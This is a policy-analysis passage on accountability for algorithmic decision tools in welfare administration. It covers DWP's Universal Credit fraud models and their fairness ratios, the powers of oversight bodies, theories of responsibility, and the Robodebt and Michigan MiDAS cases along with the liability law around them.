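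The UK auditor also disputes how DWP classifies some mistakes. When claimants fail to declare income from another benefit, the department sometimes records this as claimant error, even though it pays that benefit itself and has the figure in its records. The auditor would classify it as official error. DWP estimates overpayments from failing to consider other benefits at £62 million in the benefits it measured that year. A risk model trained on cases labelled as claimant error might learn to flag claimants for mistakes that the department could have prevented.

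The auditor has objected to this classification since 2018–19. In 2025–26 it qualified its opinion on the accounts because of material fraud and error, the 38th year it had done so. An audit office cannot order the department to act on a finding, even one it has repeated for decades.

### Choosing Universal Credit claims for review

In November 2026, DWP was testing a model that would extend the department's use of machine learning from advances to claims already in payment. IBTimes UK reported that researchers had warned the model might disadvantage some claimants. Most of what outsiders can learn about how DWP monitors such tools comes from the older advances model.

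The department had earlier told Parliament that it had no plans to publish how its fraud algorithms worked or the results of their trials, in an answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*. It used to suspend payments automatically when its software flagged them as suspicious. An official told MPs in January 2024 that the department had stopped doing this after feedback from claimants and elected representatives, according to the Big Issue.

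The Public Accounts Committee later concluded that DWP had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*, by Public Law Project, a legal charity that gave evidence to the committee, reports that the department then agreed to publish an analysis of bias. The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias DWP tells concerned MPs* quotes a senior official's promise that analysts who did not run the system would oversee the work, though they would still be the department's own staff.

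The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) assesses the model's fairness on requests scored between April 2024 and March 2025. It compares how often the model referred each group to staff and how often staff then refused the advance. It counts a refusal as a correct referral. A ratio of 1 means that the group fared the same as the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Referred by the model | Referral correct |
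|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

People aged 55 to 65 were nearly three times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, and their referrals were correct much less often. The department has not published the percentages behind these ratios. If half of the referrals in the younger group were correct, 29 per cent would be correct in the older group, and an older applicant would be about four times as likely to be referred wrongly. The ratio for people over 65 was far higher, at 49, but they made up only 0.1 per cent of the data.

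DWP regards a disparity as a good sign if the group referred more often also has a higher share of correct referrals, because the model is then referring more people from groups in which it finds more fraud. By this test, DWP classed the result for couples as "good" and the result for older applicants as a concern. The test is too generous, because the model referred couples almost as often as single people, but those referrals were correct only a quarter as often. If half of the single people's referrals were correct, couples would be wrongly referred about one and a half times as often as single people.

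The model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, and its referrals were correct about as often for both groups. Non-UK applicants were therefore at least twice as likely to be wrongly referred. The department accepted that the results for nationality and some age groups needed action, and decided to retrain the model. It still found "minimal concerns" of discrimination and kept the model in use, partly because a person always makes the decision. Green's second finding describes this kind of reasoning.

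All of these figures treat the staff member's decision as correct. If staff refused non-UK nationals too readily, the model would look more accurate for that group than it was. DWP sensibly guards against one form of this problem by mixing in some requests that the model scored as low-risk, and by not telling staff that a model made the referral or what the score was. Staff therefore cannot defer to the score, but they may still be prejudiced. An independent second decision on a sample of requests would test for that.

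The low-risk requests also let the department estimate what the model misses. It combines them with high-risk ones "in equal proportions" into a comparison sample, and reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as this sample. If high-risk requests made up half the sample and every request counted equally, the ratio could not exceed 2. The analysts must therefore have either weighted the results or drawn the same fraction from each group, but the published method does not make clear which. The ratio also does not show how often the model's referrals are correct, because that depends on the fraud rate in the sample. If 5 per cent of the sampled requests were fraudulent, about 15 per cent of referrals would be correct, compared with 58 per cent if the fraud rate were 20 per cent.

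The biggest gap is in the data on characteristics protected by equality law. Too few of the referred applicants had answered the optional equality questions, so the analysts could test only age and had no usable figures for race, sex or disability. They compared applicants who reported an illness with those who did not, but warned that illness is no substitute for disability as the law defines it.

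We cannot assume that any of these results apply to the model for choosing reviews, which has a different task and different claimants. Honest applicants for an advance waited a median of one day longer after a referral. A full review of a claim in payment may be a heavier burden, and IBTimes UK mentions claimants' stress as one concern. An MP asked DWP how many claims AI had referred each year, what share were upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. According to UK Parliament's record, DWP replied that no model refers claims "directly" for fraud investigation, but gave none of these figures. DWP does not appear to have published the new model's inputs, error rates or results by group. It could publish the error rates and results by group without telling anyone how to avoid selection.

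### What each outside body can do

The bodies that might examine such a model differ in what they can see and in what they can make an authority do:

| Body | What it can discover | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm register | What the authority chooses to enter | Nothing |
| Parliamentary committee | Officials' answers, and documents they send | Mostly explanations, given in public |
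| Audit office | Records, contracts and errors across the whole caseload | Access to records, but seldom a change to the tool |
| Inspectorate | Case files and how staff work | Often only a reply to its recommendations |
| Data protection regulator | The model, its data and how the authority uses them | Disclosure to the regulator, changes, fines |
| Court | The evidence relevant to one dispute | A new decision, and sometimes disclosure |

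Data protection regulators have the strongest combination of powers, but the Dutch regulator ruled on the childcare-benefit model only after the tax authority had stopped using it. Reviewers with access to files may still not examine a tool closely. The UK borders inspector, for example, wrote only one paragraph on the asylum tools. Disclosure can also be slow even after a court orders it, as Civio found after winning its case in Spain.

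A committee has weaker formal powers but can act sooner. DWP at first had no plans to disclose anything like its fairness analysis, but published it after the Public Accounts Committee criticised the department. The Department for Work and Pensions (2026) wrote to the committee in July about its assessment of the advances model's effectiveness, and the committee published the letter in September. *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes the committee's chair, who wants departments to be open about machine learning because the public will not otherwise trust it.

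Several bodies can review a tool and still add little independent evidence. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens living in the UK, also examined the advances model. DWP showed it classified material and assured it that nationality was not a risk factor, but the detail could not be published. IMA (2026) also drew on DWP's fairness assessment and was directed to the register entry and to reports by the audit office and the data protection regulator. The register entry repeats the fairness assessment's conclusion word for word, so the two documents provide only one analysis, by the department itself. The assurance about nationality does not rule out a disparity, because a model can refer non-UK nationals more often through other facts that are more common among them.

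Courts are the least likely to discover a problem with how DWP selects Universal Credit claims for review, because a claimant who is wrongly selected, sends in her bank statements and keeps the same payment has no reduced award to appeal against. The harm is the time that thousands of claimants like her lose and the worry they go through. DWP can count these claimants if it records the result of every review alongside the reason for selection, and an auditor with access to those records can check the count.

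## Who answers for a wrong decision

An audit may show that a tool wrongly sent thousands of people for review, but not who should answer for the error. The case handlers signed the results, their managers set the pace of work, and a company unknown to the claimants trained the model. Each may truthfully say that they could not have explained the results.

Not knowing why a system produced a score does not always excuse a case handler. People can be accountable for a decision without knowing everything that caused it, because they have to explain and justify only their own conduct. A case handler who has no idea why a score was 38 per cent can still say what they used it for, what else they read and why they thought that was enough.

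### Control and knowledge

Since Aristotle, philosophers have generally held that people are to blame for something only if they had some control over it and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. Aristotle adds in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that ignorance does not excuse people who brought it on themselves, for example by getting drunk or by neglecting to learn a law they could easily have known.

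Advisory tools weaken both conditions for responsibility, control and knowledge. A case handler can legally reject the advice, but the software may already have chosen which file to show and which facts to put at the top of the screen. Polish job-centre staff could change a profile but had little time to do so. The Dutch staff who checked childcare-benefit claims never saw the scores that had selected them. Under Aristotle's limit on ignorance as an excuse, case handlers who ignore the error rates on their screen are responsible for their own ignorance. If the office never measured those rates, the managers who skipped the test should answer for that.

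In *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making*, Gualdi and Cordella describe a dispute among scholars over whether people are accountable for AI when they lack full control of it. They consider this question too narrow, because software also changes the procedure people follow to make decisions. On that view, someone has to answer for the new procedure as well as for the individual decision.

### The responsibility gap

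The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that there may be nobody to blame for harm caused by machines that learn. We normally hold the operator responsible when a machine works as specified, and the manufacturer when it doesn't. Both judgments assume that someone could have predicted what the machine would do. But a machine that keeps learning in use changes its own rules, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict its behaviour, and blaming either of them would be unjust. Matthias concluded that society must either do without such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

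This argument applies to fewer advisory tools than one might expect, because many do not learn in use and someone decides to release each new version. Even if nobody can predict a particular error, an office can measure how often errors happen. The benefits office whose flags were right 24 times in 100 knew that about 76 in every 100 would be wrong, but not which ones. A manager who accepts that risk can answer for it, much as a dog's owner can answer for a bite she did not expect that day. A gap in responsibility remains when no reasonable test would have found that kind of error. The authority can still correct the decision, because a correction does not require anyone to be at fault.

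### Many hands and the nearest human

The problem of many hands arises when many people had some control over a decision and some knowledge of it. Dennis Thompson, the American political theorist who named the problem in 1980, opposed automatically blaming whoever is at the top, because that may punish someone who could not have known. He also opposed blaming the organisation as a whole, because that may let every individual off. He wanted to judge people on their own contributions, and thought ignorance and compulsion could be excuses.

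Deciding who answers for a wrong decision requires knowing who contributed what. Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, points out that trade secrecy makes this harder when public bodies and companies share the work. Good records can largely solve the problem of tracing contributions, but they cannot close Matthias's responsibility gap.

When nobody establishes how much the system and the person each contributed to a wrong decision, the blame may fall on whoever was closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of the same name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator may absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation. In one of Elish's cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant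 in Pennsylvania, many accounts blamed the operators. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape, but the operators thought it had closed because an indicator light had gone out. The unlit indicator showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve.

A case handler can make a similar mistake with a machine-written summary by assuming that a fact missing from the summary is also missing from the file. Elish's description also fits the case of the Detroit police chief who blamed "sloppy" investigators for a false facial recognition match. But blaming the nearest human is sometimes fair, for example when a case handler has read a letter that contradicts the summary and signs anyway.

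### Four kinds of responsibility

Disputes about who is "responsible" often run together questions that different bodies decide on different evidence:

| Kind | Who usually bears it | What someone must establish | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal responsibility for the decision | The authority | The decision was wrong or unlawful | A new decision and back payments |
| Disciplinary responsibility | The employee | The employee breached a duty of the job | Reprimand, demotion, dismissal |
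| Political responsibility | The minister or council leader | A policy failed under their leadership | Hostile questions, loss of office |
| Liability in damages | The authority or a company, seldom an official | A breach of a legal duty caused a loss | Compensation |

A tribunal can restore a benefit even if everyone involved behaved reasonably. But in English law, a claimant cannot recover damages merely because a public decision was unlawful. The claimant must also prove, for example, negligence or a breach of human rights.

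In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group of lawyers and judges, published a legal statement on harm caused by AI. According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), the statement concludes that existing English law can generally deal with such harm. It does not bind courts. In one of its examples, a hospital trust cannot escape liability for a defective diagnostic tool by blaming the developer. The law firm Mills & Reeve explains that the trust may seek a contribution from the developer afterwards.

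A benefit claimant is in a worse position than a patient because the loss is usually money. Pinsent Masons, another firm, notes that nobody is liable for purely economic harm without a "special relationship" between the parties. A claimant will seldom have one with a vendor. Strict liability for defective products would not help either, because it covers death, injury and damage to property. Stevens & Bolton report that it also applies only to AI built into a physical product. The Law Commission intends to review how the law treats pure software, according to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*.

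### Three positions

On the first view, the case handler answers for the decision and must refuse any advice they cannot assess. Italy's sole-responsibility rule comes close to this. A great advantage of this approach is that the affected person always has someone to question, who cannot shift the blame to the computer. It also gives case handlers a reason to read the case file. We expect a doctor to refuse to sign a prescription she does not understand, and losing a home or an income can be as serious as taking the wrong medicine.

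On the second view, the case handler answers for how they used the tool, and the institution answers for choosing it, testing it and setting staff working conditions. This division closely follows the two conditions of blame. A case handler can choose whether to read a letter, but only the institution can commission an evaluation, allow more time or withdraw the tool. The institution can also pay compensation and correct similar cases.

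Supporters of the third view want vendors to bear the risks that they are best placed to prevent. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made the economic case for this in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), arguing that the law should generally put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. A vendor can fix a fault once for a hundred customers, who would otherwise each have to discover it. What a vendor can prevent depends partly on how it distributes the product, so the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) advises policymakers to look at how AI systems are released. A developer can monitor and correct a model that it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that it has published.

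### An update that nobody announced

Suppose a benefits office pays a supplement to people who are too ill to work, and its software summarises their medical files. For two years the summaries have covered scanned letters, and case handlers have seldom found a mistake. Then the vendor, without telling anyone, switches to a new language model that skips scanned pages.

A case handler with 20 minutes for each claim reads the summary of a bricklayer's file, sees no specialist evidence about the bricklayer's back and refuses his claim for a supplement. The file does contain a letter from his surgeon, as a scan on page 31. Four months later a tribunal awards him the supplement with back payments, but by then he is behind with his rent.

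On the first view, the case handler answers for the refusal. They should indeed have to explain why they wrote that there was no specialist evidence without looking for it. But the rule that they refuse advice they cannot assess would not have helped, because the summaries had been reliable for two years and nothing on the screen had changed. To be safe, the case handler would have had to read every file in full, which 20 minutes did not allow. Disciplining them would also not help other claimants who were wrongly refused. If the new model caused 60 wrongful refusals before someone noticed, and one claimant in ten appealed, the tribunal would correct six and 54 would stand.

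Under the second view, a reviewer can check the records to see whether the office had told staff to check the original documents before refusing a claim, and whether staff could do so in the time allowed. If both are true, the case handler shares the fault. The office also failed by accepting a contract that did not provide for notice of updates and by not continuing to test the tool. Running ten closed claims with scanned letters through the software every Monday would have exposed the error within a week. Only the office can find the other 59 claimants and reopen their cases.

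But managers write the instructions, so an office could order staff to read everything, give them 20 minutes, and then blame them for misusing the tool. This division of responsibility is fair only if the reviewer examines the workload as well as the instructions.

The third view deals best with the cause. The vendor knew about the switch and could easily have notified the office, which did not know. The vendor may reply that it did not know how many of this office's letters were scans, but that is a weak defence if it never asked. It may also reply that the fault lay in a model another company had trained. That may be true, but it is a matter for the vendor and the developer to settle between themselves.

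None of this gets the bricklayer his rent, because he has no contract with the vendor and his loss is purely economic. The useful arrangement for him combines the second and third views. The office corrects his decision and compensates him, by law or under a voluntary scheme, and then recovers the money from the vendor. Whether it can recover the money depends on the contract terms it negotiated. If they cap the vendor's liability at a small sum, taxpayers pay for a mistake the vendor could have prevented by sending an email.

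### Robodebt: who paid and who was punished

The best-documented case of what happens after a wrong decision comes from Australia, where the government pursued social security recipients for supposed overpayments between 2015 and 2019. According to the Australian broadcaster SBS, the scheme, known as Robodebt, automatically used tax data to calculate average earnings and issue debt notices.

Averaging gives wrong answers for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefit for the second half. Her earnings average A$500 a fortnight over 26 fortnights, so the calculation shows A$500 of undeclared income in every fortnight for which she truthfully reported none. Staff used to investigate such mismatches, for instance by contacting employers, but under Robodebt the recipient had to disprove the debt, perhaps with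 payslips from years earlier. In November 2019 the government conceded in a test case that a debt based on averaging was unlawful.

Robodebt removed the human review that advisory tools are supposed to keep. A case handler with the file might have noticed when the student's job ended. But restoring the review would not have been enough if managers had told staff to treat the averaged income as proof. The method had no basis in law, and a case handler's signature would not have made it lawful.

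A royal commission into Robodebt reported in July 2023. The government's *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*, by Gallagher, Rowland and Plibersek, quotes the commission's verdict that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The consequences since then have differed greatly between the four kinds of responsibility.

In its 2024 report, the disciplinary inquiry found that 12 public servants had broken their code of conduct 97 times, according to Ransley's *Kathryn Campbell among 12 public servants found to have breached the code*. Two of them, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, were former department heads. The other ten, whom the inquiry did not name, accounted for 72 of the breaches. ACS's *Failure of government* notes that some of them had misled ministers and senior officials about whether the scheme was lawful or accurate. SBS reports that the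 inquiry held no one person wholly to blame and described a chain of individual failures, an example of the problem of many hands. The four who still worked in the public service received fines, demotions, reprimands or a pay cut, but there was no framework for punishing the other eight.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission then investigated five officials and Scott Morrison, a former prime minister who was social services minister while the scheme was being developed. In March 2026, the commission announced that two of the officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC, 2026). It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled another department's officers while they prepared a cabinet submission in 2015, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four people, including Morrison and Campbell (ACOSS, 2026).

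Both findings are about concealing information from people entitled to it, which the officials could have avoided without understanding software. Neither official will be prosecuted. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, and that a criminal court could not hear key admissions from the investigation. An inquiry of this kind may get fuller explanations than a criminal trial but make punishment less likely.

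The state paid the compensation, beginning with a settlement of A$112 million, including legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. Evidence from the royal commission later led to a new agreement, which Beach (2026) approved on 23 June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The claimants' case had come to include misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that depends on officials knowing that they were acting unlawfully or being recklessly indifferent to it, so information about what officials knew was very valuable to the victims. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people will share another A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each, and that the total cost to the government is more than A$2.4 billion.

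Contrary to Elish's pattern, senior officials took most of the blame here, partly because the scheme had left so few case handlers who could be blamed, and partly because a commission with strong powers examined the records. The process still took from 2019 to 2026, and most of those at fault had left before anyone could discipline them.

### The Michigan unemployment cases

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to find fraud. When it detected a mismatch, such as one created by averaging a worker's earnings over several months, it sent questions to the claimant's online account. Many claimants no longer looked at these accounts. If a claimant did not answer within ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud without staff review. The agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took the money from wages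 and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from the system's first two years. Of about 40,000 findings that the software had made alone, 85 per cent were wrong. Of about 22,600 made with some staff involvement, 44 per cent were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the difference in error rates does not exactly measure the effect of staff involvement. But a human safeguard that let through thousands of false accusations of fraud is hard to defend.

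In *Cahoo v. SAS*, claimants sued individual officials and the companies that helped create and run the system, including SAS and FAST Enterprises. American officials have qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. In 2019 a federal appeals court refused to dismiss the case against the officials on that ground. It held that the right to notice and a hearing before the state takes someone's property was clearly established, and that the claimants had plausibly alleged a violation. That decision let the claim continue, but in 2023 the same court ruled for the defendants, which ended the federal case without establishing that any official or company was liable.

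Such claims are difficult because federal civil rights law does not make officials liable simply for being in charge. Claimants must link their loss to each defendant's own conduct. When a vendor wrote the software, another company managed the project and the agency chose the settings, each defendant can blame the others.

A separate case against the agency itself, *Bauserman*, was more successful. Michigan's Supreme Court held in 2022 that people could seek damages from the state for violations of its constitution. The state agreed that year to pay $20 million, so the institution paid, as in Australia. Neither case gives much reason to rely on lawsuits against individual officials, and *Cahoo* suggests that suing vendors directly may be no easier.

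### Developers, deployers and the Joint Committee

In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their products. Those organisations often have fewer resources and are less able to identify risks, and the committee wants whoever can best prevent the harm to be responsible for it. This is the third position, applied to AI in general and not only to tools that advise case handlers.

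The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) traces the problem to UK rules that mostly apply when someone puts a system to use, and to regulators' lack of power to test a system before release or stop the release. The committee therefore recommends a dedicated AI Bill and a single independent regulator. Everyone who designs, develops or uses AI would have to exercise due diligence, with duties that depend on their role and how serious the risk is. High-risk systems would need approval in advance. The committee states that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" does not amount to meaningful involvement.

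The committee's description of a weak deployer fits a town council better than a large department such as DWP, which can hire its own analysts and refuse a bad contract. Graded duties could allow for that difference, but the report does not draft the clauses, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). It therefore leaves open how much a council could rely on a vendor's assurances before the council itself was at fault.

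The government promised legislation on the most powerful AI models in July 2024. Its response to the committee was due by 14 November 2026, but it had not issued one when Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) appeared on 1 December. In the meantime, a second parliamentary committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, had published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists liability and redress among the gaps in AI law.

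A duty of due diligence would probably have made the vendor in the bricklayer's case announce its update, but he would not necessarily have received compensation for his rent arrears. A regulator's fine normally goes to the state, so a bill would also have to give people like him a claim to compensation and specify whether that claim is against the authority or the company.
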